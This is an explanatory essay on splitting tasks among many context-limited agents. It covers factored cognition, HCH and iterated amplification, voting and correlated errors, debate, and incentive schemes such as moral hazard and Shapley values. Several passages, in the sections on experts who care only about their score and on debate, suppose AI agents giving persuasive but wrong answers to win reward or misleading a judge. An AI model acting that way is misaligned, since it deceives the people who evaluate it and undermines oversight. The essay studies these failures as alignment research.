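# Splitting a task among many agents with limited context and time, and giving each one a reason to do it well

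## The problem: a task that no participant sees whole

Task decomposition means splitting a large task into smaller pieces for different workers, or agents, which can be people or AI models. Ordinarily, the agents know what the whole task is for. Since the late 2010s, researchers in AI alignment (the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend) have studied a stricter form, in which each agent has a few minutes, sees one piece, and may not know what larger task it belongs to.

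The research non-profit Ought explained the idea with a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about spontaneously broken supersymmetry, a physics topic she has never heard of. She probably can't learn enough in time, but she can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy is as able and motivated as she is and also has only 15 minutes, but the copies run so fast that she gets their answers immediately. One might look up what supersymmetry is while another works through the simplest known example. Together the copies work for 25 hours. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, the total passes 2,500 hours, though nobody has worked for more than 15 minutes or seen more than a small part of the work.

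Getting a good answer depends on four things. First, the woman at the top, who is the coordinator, has to divide the question into subtasks and word each one so that a copy who has never seen the question can do it. Second, she has to assign the subtasks under a time limit and plan for those that come back half done or not at all. Third, she has to recombine the answers within her own time limit. If she uses all 100 copies, she has nine seconds for each, including the time to write the subtask. Fourth, somebody has to motivate the copies. The thought experiment skips this part because a copy of her wants what she wants, but hired strangers and trained models might not.

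### Self-contained subtasks

A subtask is self-contained if an agent can solve it without knowing the larger task. One example is "Write a function that decides whether a whole number is prime", which a programmer can do and test in ten minutes without knowing what the function is for. "Fix the second step so that the total comes out right" is not self-contained, because an agent given only that instruction doesn't know what the second step is, what the total refers to, or what would make it right.

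This is much harsher than ordinary division of labour. An engineer who designs brakes may know little about engines, but she knows she is working on a car, so she can pick the sensible reading of a vague instruction or mention a problem that nobody asked her about. An agent who sees only one piece can do neither, so the coordinator has to foresee what the agent will need and write it down. The length of those instructions is limited, because every agent also has a context limit, the most material it can read or hold in view while it works. In one experiment with people, Ought set that limit at 650 characters, or about 100 words, for the participants who judged answers.

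Ought's definition calls for pieces that are small and only "mostly" independent. How small they can be depends on how strongly the parts of the task constrain each other. *An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks* (2025) measures this for tasks made up of unknowns and constraints. It represents each unknown as a point, joins two points whenever a constraint mentions both, and measures how close the resulting graph is to a tree. The closer it is, the smaller the groups of unknowns that separate agents can work on. Their solutions combine into a solution of the whole task as long as any unknown shared by two groups has the same value in both. If every choice constrains every other, the task can't be divided this way, and splitting it anyway mostly creates disagreements for the coordinator to resolve.

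### Relay, single layer and tree

In a relay, each agent works until its time runs out and leaves notes for the next, so nobody has to plan the division in advance. But the notes pile up, and each new agent has to spend time reading them. If an agent has ten minutes and the notes take eight to read, two minutes remain for new work. Eventually, every agent may spend its whole turn catching up.

A single layer of parallel workers avoids the pile-up. The coordinator writes all the subtasks at the start, the agents work at the same time, and the task takes about as long as the slowest agent plus the time to combine the answers. The difficulty moves to the coordinator, who has to decide how to divide the whole task before seeing any results and then take in every answer. A coordinator who can take in only ten answers can split the task into at most ten pieces.

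A tree removes this ceiling, because a worker whose subtask is too big can split it again and delegate the pieces. If each agent reads at most ten answers, three levels of delegation reach 1,000 pieces and six levels reach a million. But an agent who delegates can't finish until everyone below has finished. Ought's thought experiment avoids this delay by making the copies arbitrarily fast. A real coordinator with a ten-minute limit has to wait or pass her half-finished work to a stranger, which turns that part of the tree into a relay.

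Software designers still use close variants of all three. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small language models, runs independent subtasks in parallel, runs dependent ones in sequence, and puts a manager over workers for the hardest jobs. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal AI agents, gives each worker a separate context so that the coordinator's doesn't fill up.

### HCH and iterated amplification

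The tree entered alignment research as an answer to the question of what a person's considered judgment would be on a matter too hard for that person to think through. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a definition in January 2016. His later post on the forum LessWrong, *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), describes a man called Hugh who can ask a machine questions. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who consults another copy, and so on. Christiano called the process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He offered it as the most precise statement he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", but acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

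Readers found some of them at once. One asked how the recursion ever ends. If Hugh's habit is to pass a hard question to the machine, every copy has the same habit, and nobody does any work. Another reader replied that the fault is only in Hugh's habit, and that he should instead answer what he can, split what he can't into smaller questions, and report back when he gets nowhere. Given a mathematical conjecture, for instance, Hugh might name three lemmas that would settle it and ask for a proof of each. This works if the questions do get smaller at each step.

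A more serious objection is that the definition can have more than one solution. For example, a machine might always return a message so persuasive that whoever reads it repeats it. Hugh, consulting that machine, would give the same answer as the machine, so the machine satisfies the definition too. Christiano agreed that there is a whole class of solutions when the chain of questions never ends, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

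A commenter proposed a tree of this kind with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and can ask ten questions of the level below. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass along pointers (references to long documents) instead of only short messages. He added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter was one of them, and pointed out that a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. Both men were relying on intuition. A full tree of that size contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years, so the disagreement is about whether an understanding that normally takes one person months to build can exist as written pieces that each take no more than a day to absorb, rather than about the amount of labour.

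No one can hire a billion Hughs, and iterated amplification is a proposal for getting the effect of the tree without building it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe it as a way to build up a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) has a compact notation for the version that works by imitation. Write Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. The human can split the question, put the parts to M, and combine what comes back. Now train M to give the answers that Amp(M) gives, and repeat:

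M₁ ≈ Amp(M₀), M₂ ≈ Amp(M₁), M₃ ≈ Amp(M₂), …

If M₀ imitates Hugh working alone, then M₁ imitates Hugh with one layer of helpers, M₂ imitates Hugh with two layers, and each takes only one model run. HCH is the ideal case in which another round changes nothing, so M = Amp(M).

The "≈" matters because each round of training copies the last one imperfectly, and the next round builds on that copy. The 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues reports that the method learned complex behaviour efficiently, but in algorithmic environments, where a correct way to split the problem exists and a program can check the result. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei called their exploration preliminary.

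A model can also be trained to satisfy the tree instead of imitating it. The model produces an answer, a human who can consult the same model evaluates it, and the evaluation serves as the reward. Christiano noted that neither version can outperform the underlying learning algorithm. His hunch was that the reward version would probably make full use of that algorithm and the imitation version probably wouldn't. He also noted that in both versions, being more cautious about which answers the human accepts makes the system safer but less capable.

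### The Factored Cognition Hypothesis

All of this assumes that thinking can be divided into parts. Ought (2018) made that assumption its research question, asking whether people could answer difficult questions by splitting the work among "individual agents who don't know the big picture". Thinking done this way is called factored cognition. The Factored Cognition Hypothesis is that complex thinking tasks can be solved by repeatedly splitting them into self-contained subtasks, each easier than the original.

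The boldness of the hypothesis depends on which tasks it covers. It is plainly true for long multiplication, which schoolchildren learn to break into smaller steps. The version that matters to alignment covers nearly everything a capable person could work out given years, because people are unlikely to make much use of a method that keeps a system under supervision but leaves it far weaker than competing systems.

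One reason to split a task among many people, rather than have one person think for longer, is to get training data. Training a model to deliberate requires records of people deliberating, and Ought knew of only one concrete way to get them, which was to have people take explicit steps in narrow contexts and record each step. If one person works full-time on a single problem for ten years, or roughly 20,000 hours, the result is one example at the end of the ten years. The same hours split into ten-minute pieces produce 120,000 examples, and with enough people the first batch is ready the same day.

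Short pieces of work are also easier to check. A reviewer can read ten minutes of work along with everything its maker saw, and judge whether the step was reasonable. When one person has spent ten years on a problem, most of what shaped the conclusion is in that person's head. Ought later drew the same contrast in a tutorial, between process-based systems, in which people supervise the individual reasoning steps, and outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final result. Small steps make supervision possible but not sufficient, because a chain of steps can lead to a bad result even when each one looks fine to a reviewer who can't see the whole.

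### Producing an answer and judging one

Agents can split up the work of producing an answer (factored generation) or of judging existing answers (factored evaluation). Ought illustrated the difference with a toy task. In the generation version, a participant has to answer the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" with a list. In the evaluation version, the participant has to pick the better of two proposed answers, "dog" and "cat".

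When a question is harder, the judge splits the judging among several people. In an experiment on arguments about film reviews, Ought (2020) showed some participants one subclaim with its supporting quotations and rebuttals, and asked them how likely the subclaim was to be true, from 0% to 100%. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rated how credible the main claim was.

Ought switched from generating answers to evaluating them in March 2019. One reason was that generation required enormous trees of subtasks for any interesting task, though the trees later grew large under evaluation too. Its other reasons apply more generally. If an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, rebuilding that ability from ten-minute pieces of work is wasted effort. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with Sudoku. Finally, evaluation is better suited to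 training. A demonstration gives a model one good answer to copy, but a model that can't copy it exactly also needs to learn which errors are worse than others, and it can learn this from comparisons between two answers.

The Sudoku comparison makes the method look a little better than it is. Anyone can check a filled grid, because the rules are few and each applies to one row, column or box. Advice about whether to have an operation can't be checked against rules like these, and the person who asked for it is usually the least able to judge it.

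### Experts who care only about their score

Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought gave a talk on that case in June 2019, and Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* is the written version. In his example, someone has to choose between glasses and laser eye surgery. One expert advises against surgery, saying the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another recommends it, saying it pays for itself within ten years. Suppose neither expert cares about the patient's eyes. A human expert cares about the fee, and a model in training adjusts towards whatever earns reward.

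Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another to act on its behalf, and their interests differ. The usual remedy is to pay by results, but here the results may take years to appear and be hard to interpret, and the patient can't follow the experts' full reasoning either. If she pays for the answer that sounds better, the experts will give her answers that sound good but may be wrong.

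The patient can check the answers to some questions herself. If she asks which considerations come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts about the surgery, she can read the posts and pay the expert whose list matches them. A few answers like that let her judge a harder question, such as which considerations should matter to her, and she can then use that answer to compare the two options and return to the yes-or-no question. This scheme uses factored evaluation to decide whom to pay. It works only if every answer along the way is judged well, and when different judges handle different answers, each judge also needs a reason to be careful. Stuhlmüller's question therefore applies to the judges as well as the two experts. If the people or models doing the work care only about their score, what scoring would make them as helpful as experts who wanted to help?

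## Theory: when the pieces can be put back together

Suppose for now that every agent does its honest best without needing to be paid. A task split into many pieces can still fail, because each agent might spoil the work of all the others.

### How errors grow, and how voting removes them

If one wrong step ruins a task, and each of its s steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pˢ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, a hundred about 37% of the time, and a thousand about 0.004% of the time.

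The usual fix is to give the same step to several agents and let them vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) analyses one such rule and uses it to solve a puzzle of just over a million moves with a small language model. A coordinator keeps asking new agents for an answer until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

The chance that the right answer wins is easy to derive when it faces a single rival. Each vote is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p. Any run of votes that the right answer wins contains some number n of wrong votes and n + k right ones, so its probability is pⁿ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ. Now flip every vote. The flipped run is one that the wrong answer wins, and its probability is (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵏpⁿ. The original run is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its flipped version, whatever n is. Since every winning run pairs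 off with a losing run in this way, the odds on the right answer are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. Written as a probability, that is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.99, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds by 99. For a task of one million steps, the results are:

| Lead k | Chance that one step goes wrong | Average votes per step | Chance that all million steps go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 | practically 0 |
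| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.04 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.06 | about 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.08 | about 99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so a billion steps at p = 0.99 need a lead of just five for a 90% chance of success. The quality of the agents has a far larger effect on the number of votes needed. If p is 0.6, a 90% chance of success on a million steps takes a lead of 40 and about 200 votes per step.

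Voting also works better on small pieces. When agents vote on blocks of many steps instead of single steps, two agents rarely produce the same sequence, so votes for the right one accumulate slowly. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, if each step is correct with probability p = 0.99, voting on blocks of 1,000 steps takes about 23,000 times as much computation as voting on each step.

All this works only when different agents can give the same answer. Agents choosing the next move in a puzzle may well write the same move, but they won't write the same five subquestions when they divide up a question. To choose a division, Meyerson and colleagues have some agents propose divisions and others vote among the proposals. They have tried this only in preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers.

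### When agents make the same mistake

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the right answer is likelier than any wrong one. The right answer doesn't need a majority. If 40% of agents choose it and the rest split evenly among four wrong answers, it will usually win. But if the other 60% all choose the same wrong answer, voting is less accurate than asking one agent. Requiring a lead of four votes then gives the right answer about 16% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time.

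A high average success rate can hide a step like that. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, and agents are right 99% of the time on all but one. On that step they are right 40% of the time and tend to make the same mistake. The average is still almost 99%, but with a lead of four the task fails more than four times out of five, and raising the lead makes it fail more often. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves, without assuming that errors are independent, that the whole task can't be more reliable than its weakest step.

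Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps of this kind in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a line. Most moves had an error rate near zero. On a few, OpenAI's o4-mini model was wrong more than half the time once n reached 12, and voting settled on the same wrong move however many votes the coordinator collected. Each agent saw only the current position, so later agents could not go back and undo a wrong move. To restore a little context, Pushkin and Abbé have agents plan eight moves ahead when the first votes on a move disagree, so that they can notice when a tempting move leads to a dead end. With this change, o4-mini solved the puzzle up to n = 13 (195 moves), whereas full isolation failed beyond n = 11 (143 moves).

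The hard moves differed from model to model, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that mixing models might help too. Whether it does depends on the subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote didn't always select it.

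The loss has a simple formula. Suppose N agents are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ (0 means that they err independently, 1 that they err together). The variance of the share of right votes, which measures how far that share strays from p, is then

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses this to show that the variance doesn't vanish as N grows. N correlated agents reduce it only as much as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones would. At ρ = 0.2, a hundred agents are equivalent to slightly under five independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above five. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) compared two statistical models on 174,384 votes by 28 language models on yes-or-no screening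 tasks. The one that allowed for correlated errors fit better, with an R² of 0.967 (1 is a perfect fit) against 0.840 for the one that assumed independence.

Adding voters can drive the error rate toward zero even when the agents' errors are correlated. Aksu proves that a shared cause of error prevents this exactly when it can push the agents below even odds of being right. If a confusing question lowers each agent's accuracy from 90% to 60%, more votes still help. If it lowers accuracy to 30%, and such questions make up 5% of the total, the error rate settles at about 5% as the committee grows.

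A coordinator in that position may do better to add a checker than more voters. Aksu calculates that when a checker accepts an answer, the odds that it is right are multiplied by the rate at which the checker accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Suppose an answer has odds of 9 to 1 (90%) and the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the checker accepts the answer, its odds rise to 85.5 to 1, or nearly 99%. But the checker's errors have to be independent of the answerer's. A checker who is misled in the same way as the answerer adds nothing on the questions where help is most needed.

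### The size of a tree

A relay needs one turn per agent, but in a tree each agent that delegates needs two, one to write the subquestions and one to combine the answers. Suppose each of these agents asks five subquestions and there are four levels of delegation. The tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 inner nodes, where agents delegate, and 5⁴ = 625 leaves, where agents only answer. That makes 2 × 156 + 625 = 937 turns, or 156 hours of work at ten minutes each.

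The elapsed time is much shorter. Four rounds of asking, one of answering and four of combining take 90 minutes if 625 agents are free at the same time and none is late. A fifth level of delegation would add only 20 minutes but raise the work to 781 hours.

One third of the 937 turns go to the overhead of asking subquestions and combining answers. That share falls to 18% with ten subquestions per node and rises to about two thirds with two. If each turn is 99% reliable and one bad turn spoils the final answer, the five-way tree succeeds about once in 12,000 attempts. Voting on each turn until one answer leads by three would raise the success rate to 99.9% for about three times the work, but only if errors are independent and votes can match. Those conditions are hard to meet in the 156 turns that produce subquestions.

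### The cost of catching up

In a relay, each agent has less time for new work than the one before because it has more notes to catch up on. If a turn lasts T minutes and catching up takes r minutes, T − r minutes remain, and no time is left once r reaches T.

Suppose turns last ten minutes and each agent adds notes that take half a minute to read. The first agent has ten minutes for new work, the second has nine and a half, and the twenty-first has none. The first twenty do 105 minutes of new work in total, and a thousand more agents would add nothing. In a tree, the same formula applies to the agent who combines the answers. If each answer takes a minute to read, five take up half of her ten minutes and ten take up all of it, so she can't widen the tree just to reduce coordination.

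Shorter notes take less time to read but leave things out. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model this trade-off for chains of language-model agents. An agent makes more mistakes as material accumulates in its context, so a fresh agent is more accurate, but every handoff loses something. Their running example is reconciling a ledger, one transaction per step. They assume plausible figures rather than measured ones. An agent's error rate is about 1% at the start, 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth, and each handoff lowers the chance of success by about 2%.

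On those numbers, a single agent gets through 100 transactions without a mistake about once in 50,000 attempts. Twenty agents who take five transactions each succeed 16% of the time. A hundred agents who take one each succeed 5% of the time, because they make 99 handoffs. So the smallest piece isn't the best here, although it was in the million-move puzzle. A handoff in that puzzle loses nothing, because the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy are all the next agent needs.

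Anchan and Sen then measured both effects for one model on one ledger task. They predicted that splitting would start to help at about 10 transactions, and it did help at 20, 50 and 100. They tested nothing shorter than 20, so the predicted threshold remains untested. They also cite an earlier study that found a similar trade-off when models process long documents in chunks.

Their model helps explain why theorists have proved apparently opposite things about teams. Some proofs show that a single agent does at least as well as a team with the same information, assuming the agent uses a long context as effectively as a short one. Other proofs show that a team's advantage grows without limit as the task gets longer, but they assume the team gets several attempts at each step while the single agent gets one.

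### Tasks that resist splitting

For some tasks, there is a provable minimum length for the notes, however clever the agents are. Communication complexity is the study of such minimums: the fewest bits (yes-or-no signals) that two parties must exchange to answer a question when each holds only part of the data.

Its standard hard case is set disjointness, in which two workers each hold a list of names and want to know whether any name is on both. If each list has at most k names, the number of bits they must exchange grows in proportion to k, even if they may use random choices and accept a small chance of error, according to *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems* (2013). A fixed-length summary of each list is therefore not enough as the lists grow. Johan Håstad and Avi Wigderson found a method that needs only a number of bits proportional to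 k, as *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) recounts.

Checking whether the two lists are identical takes far less communication. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describe how to do it. Each worker writes the list as a string of 0s and 1s, with one position for every possible name. Both then look at the same randomly chosen positions and report whether the number of 1s there is odd or even. If the lists are identical, the reports always match. If not, the reports differ half the time. Repeating this twenty times with new random positions reduces the chance of missing a difference to about one in a million, however long the lists are. The method can't find a shared name, because a name on both lists has no effect on whether the reports match.

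The lower bound describes the worst case. *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions* (2026) covers the case where the two lists are statistically independent. With n possible names, the cost then falls from the order of n to the order of √n. For a million possible names, that means roughly a thousand bits instead of a million.

A coordinator can often do better by dividing the task differently. The difficulty comes from giving each worker one whole list. The coordinator could instead give one worker every name beginning with A from both lists, another every B, and so on. If each list has 26,000 names and the initials are evenly spread, each worker reads only 2,000 names and sends back one bit. The coordinator then only has to check whether anyone answered yes. The bound on total communication still holds, because all 52,000 names have to reach some worker. If too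 many names begin with one letter, the coordinator can divide that group again by the second letter.

The cut works because identical names have identical initials. It fails if one list says Liz where the other says Elizabeth, because the two entries go to different workers and neither sees a match. It fails more thoroughly for a question like "Has anyone on this list ever met anyone on that one?", where every pair of names has to be checked. Dividing each list into 26 groups then produces 676 pairs of groups, and the workers together have to read each name 26 times. A good cut depends on knowing something about the task in advance. Meyerson and colleagues took theirs from the rules of the puzzle, and they leave open both how to find good cuts automatically and whether some important problems have none.

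### Knowledge that needs its holder present

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, raises a problem that counting bits doesn't capture. Some knowledge is useful only if the person who has it is there at the right moment. A programmer can work with the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac, despite its exceptions, because she remembers them without being asked when she sees a file path or code that draws windows on the screen. Similarly, someone may sit silently through a meeting until a colleague proposes something she tried last week without success. Byrnes argues that under factored cognition, she would have handed in her report and left before the proposal came up.

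Another writer on factored cognition replied that he had reached a similar conclusion, but that the problem might still be solvable. That is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem. One possible solution is to add lookouts, agents who each read every step and watch for one kind of trouble. For file paths, this would work about as well as a checklist. But fifty lookouts who each spend one minute on each of the 937 turns in the tree above would add about 780 hours to a 156-hour job. Somebody also has to write down what each lookout should watch for, and experts often can't list the cues they respond to.

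The objection is weaker for general knowledge than for knowledge gained during the task. If every agent is a copy of the same well-trained model, each one already knows about file paths when it starts. But a fresh copy doesn't know what another copy tried an hour ago unless the coordinator passes on a note about it. The knowledge most at risk is therefore the kind a person picks up by working on one problem for a long time.

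### What complexity theory says about ideal trees

In theory, a tree of ideal agents can solve a very wide range of problems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes this range with a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. Trees of delegation whose depth is limited in the same way can solve exactly these problems, even if the number of agents is astronomical. They can't solve problems outside PSPACE because a single computer can work through such a tree one branch at a time, remembering only the branch it is on.

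For example, to count the prime numbers below 2⁶⁰, the coordinator halves the range, asks for the count in each half and adds the two. Every agent below does the same until a range contains one number, which an agent can test directly. If each turn took ten minutes, the tree of agents would finish in about 20 hours, but it would have more than 10¹⁸ leaves and use some 66 trillion years of labour.

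Irving and colleagues proposed debate partly as a way around this. Two AI agents compete to convince a judge. One claims a total for the whole range and a count for each half that add up to it. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too, and the rival says which. They then split that half in the same way, and after about 60 rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge tests that number and checks the additions along this one path instead of the whole tree. With perfect play and a judge limited to a polynomial amount of computation, debate can also settle every problem in PSPACE.

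In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out an entire computation and the other points to a single faulty step. The judge inspects only that step, and reads about 23 bits for a computation with a million elementary operations.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only", and several of the assumptions are far from true of real agents. The proof replaces the human judge with an algorithm that always applies its rule correctly, whereas people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that later work extends similar guarantees to debaters with limited power. In a simulation with random events, a dishonest debater can pick events that each look plausible but together lead to a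 very improbable result, and Irving and colleagues had no general solution to this problem.

The prime-counting tree also comes with a method for splitting the problem and combining the answers, which is to halve the range and add the counts. The theorem guarantees that some such method exists for every problem in PSPACE, but PSPACE contains only formally defined problems. Nobody has a method like this for deciding whether a patient should have eye surgery. The evidence for that decision comes from different sources and varies in quality, and Irving and colleagues doubt that focusing on one consideration at a time will always give the right answer when combining them takes more than addition.

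Mistakes that the agents share would be a bigger worry than scattered ones. If agents in the prime-counting tree were right 99% of the time and erred independently, voting at every turn until one answer led by ten votes would give the entire tree a 96% chance of success. But if all the agents are copies of one model that misjudges a certain kind of number, every voter will make that mistake wherever such a number comes up.

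## Theory: rewarding each agent when the joint result can be scored

Suppose the agents care only about their pay, and the coordinator can score the joint result, for example by running tests on a finished program, but nobody can observe how hard each agent works. Each agent bears the burden of its own effort, while much of the benefit goes to others. Economists call this situation moral hazard, and *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) analyses it for many agents working together.

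### Sharing the output

In the simplest case, a team's output in dollars is the sum of its members' efforts, and effort e costs an agent e²/2 dollars, so each further bit of effort costs more than the last. An agent who keeps everything she produces stops at e = 1, where a little more effort would cost her as much as it earned. If n agents share the output equally, she receives only 1/n of what she adds, so she stops at e = 1/n. A hundred agents then produce $1 in total instead of $100. After the cost of effort, the team is left with about $1 instead of $50.

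This is free-riding, or doing less than one's part because the reward depends mostly on others. Dividing the reward unequally doesn't help. Each agent's effort equals its share of the reward, so an agent with a share of one half puts in an effort of one half, and the efforts add up to one because the shares do.

No rule solves the problem if pay depends only on total output and always adds up to it. This is Holmström's theorem, and *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof. Suppose all 100 agents are working at e = 1, and one of them slacks just enough to reduce output by a cent. She saves nearly a cent's worth of effort, so her pay has to fall by about a cent to deter her. But the coordinator can't tell who slacked, so everyone's pay has to fall by about a cent, which is about a dollar in total. If pay always adds up to output, total pay can fall by only one cent.

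An outsider who keeps whatever the agents don't receive can solve this problem. Suppose the outsider pays each of 100 agents 75 cents if output reaches $100, keeping the other $25, and pays nothing if it falls short. If the others do their part, an agent who puts in 50 cents' worth of effort earns 75 cents, while one who slacks earns nothing. Holmström concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among the members. The coordinator of a split task could act as the owner.

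This arrangement is fragile. An agent who expects somebody else to fall short has no reason to work, so it is also stable for nobody to work. *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984) points out that the outsider also has a motive to cheat. In the example, the outsider keeps $25 if the team succeeds but $99.90 if it falls ten cents short, so the outsider would gain by secretly paying one agent to slack.

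*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that Holmström's remedy doesn't work in general when agents dislike risk. But their dislike of risk can allow an exact division of the output to work. Under what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, all agents but one are punished if the result is poor. The agent who escapes can receive what the others lose, so no money has to leave the team. Holmström's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to an agent however much she has.

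Random variation in output makes it harder to detect that one agent has stopped working in a large team than in a small one. If one agent in a team of five stops, output falls by a fifth, but in a team of a hundred the drop may be no bigger than ordinary random variation. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, find that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the payer sees only the joint output.

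Better information about individual agents helps more than a cleverer way of dividing the total. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that a rule can divide the whole output and still produce efficient effort if pay can also depend on a ranking of the agents' efforts. In Holmström's analysis, comparing agents helps only because it reveals something about what each one did, and competition has no value in itself.

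### Weak incentives in a long chain

The output in this example grows a little with each agent's effort. But in many split tasks, one bad step ruins the whole result. For example, a chain might have 300 steps, each done by a different agent. One agent can raise her reliability from 90% to 99% by taking care, which costs her a dollar's worth of effort. The coordinator pays her a bonus if the whole chain succeeds.

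If her colleagues are each 99% reliable, the other 299 steps all succeed only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹). The rest of the time, the chain fails whatever she does. Her care therefore raises the chance of joint success by 9% of 5%, or about 0.45 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $224 to make her care worthwhile.

She would collect that bonus about once in 20 attempts, so it costs the coordinator $11 per attempt on average. Paying for her step alone would cost the same on average, because she would need a bonus of $11.11 and would earn it 99% of the time. A longer chain keeps the average cost the same but replaces an almost certain $11 with a small chance of $224. That is worse for anyone who dislikes risk, and it is a poor signal for an agent that learns from its rewards, since careful work usually earns nothing.

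Her incentive also depends on how reliable she thinks the others are. If she thinks they are 98% reliable instead of 99%, the chance that all 299 succeed drops to about 0.24%. Being careful still costs her a dollar but now adds only five cents to her expected bonus, so she stops, and anyone who finds out has less reason to be careful too. Scoring the work more often greatly reduces the bonus needed. If the coordinator can check the result after every ten steps and pay for each block separately, about $12 is enough.

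*Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022) studies a general version of this arrangement, in which each agent either works or doesn't, the project either succeeds or fails, and the coordinator promises each agent a payment for success. Such payments can motivate any group of agents, as long as none of them has a costly job that adds nothing to the chance of success. But in the chain above, the 300 bonuses add up to about $67,000, so the coordinator loses money unless success is worth more than that.

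### Marginal contribution and the Shapley value

If the coordinator can work out what the result would have been without a particular agent, pay can depend on the difference. Working out how much of a joint result is due to each agent is known as credit assignment. Write N for the whole set of n agents, and v(S) for the value of the result when only the agents in a group S contribute. Agent i's marginal contribution is

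v(N) − v(N without i)

The agent can't affect the second term, so she gains the full value of any improvement she makes to the result, which removes the motive to free-ride.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined. In symbols, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

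The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of agents in S, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The agents' Shapley values always add up to v(N), so the whole result is divided among them.

Suppose two agents work on a task worth 1, and both do their work correctly. The payments depend on how their work fits together:

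| How the work fits together | Marginal contribution of each | Total paid | Shapley value of each | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each does half, and each half is useful alone | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Each does half, and neither half is useful alone | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both do the same subtask, and either answer suffices | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

When both agents do the same subtask, removing either one doesn't change the joint result, so a reward equal to marginal contribution is zero for each. The Shapley value averages an agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the agents could join. If the subtask is worth 1, the first agent to join adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each agent is first in half the orders, so each gets one half.

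When a task is split in two and neither half is useful alone, paying each agent its marginal contribution costs twice what the result is worth, and the excess grows quickly with the number of pieces. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, by Nisan and Ronen, applies this kind of payment to sending a message along the cheapest path through a network, where each link has a different owner who alone knows its cost. Each owner on the path is paid the cost of the best path that avoids their link, minus the cost of the other links on the chosen path, and so has no reason to misstate their cost. But if the path has ten links that cost $1 each, and the best alternative to any of them is a separate path costing $20, each owner gets $20 − $9 = $11. The coordinator pays $110 for a path that costs $10, which is also far more than the alternative's $20 cost.

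Paying each agent its Shapley value avoids that cost but brings back free-riding. In a chain of 300 necessary steps, each agent gets 1/300 of the value of success, the same as an equal split, so an agent whose care is worth $300 to the team gains only $1 from it.

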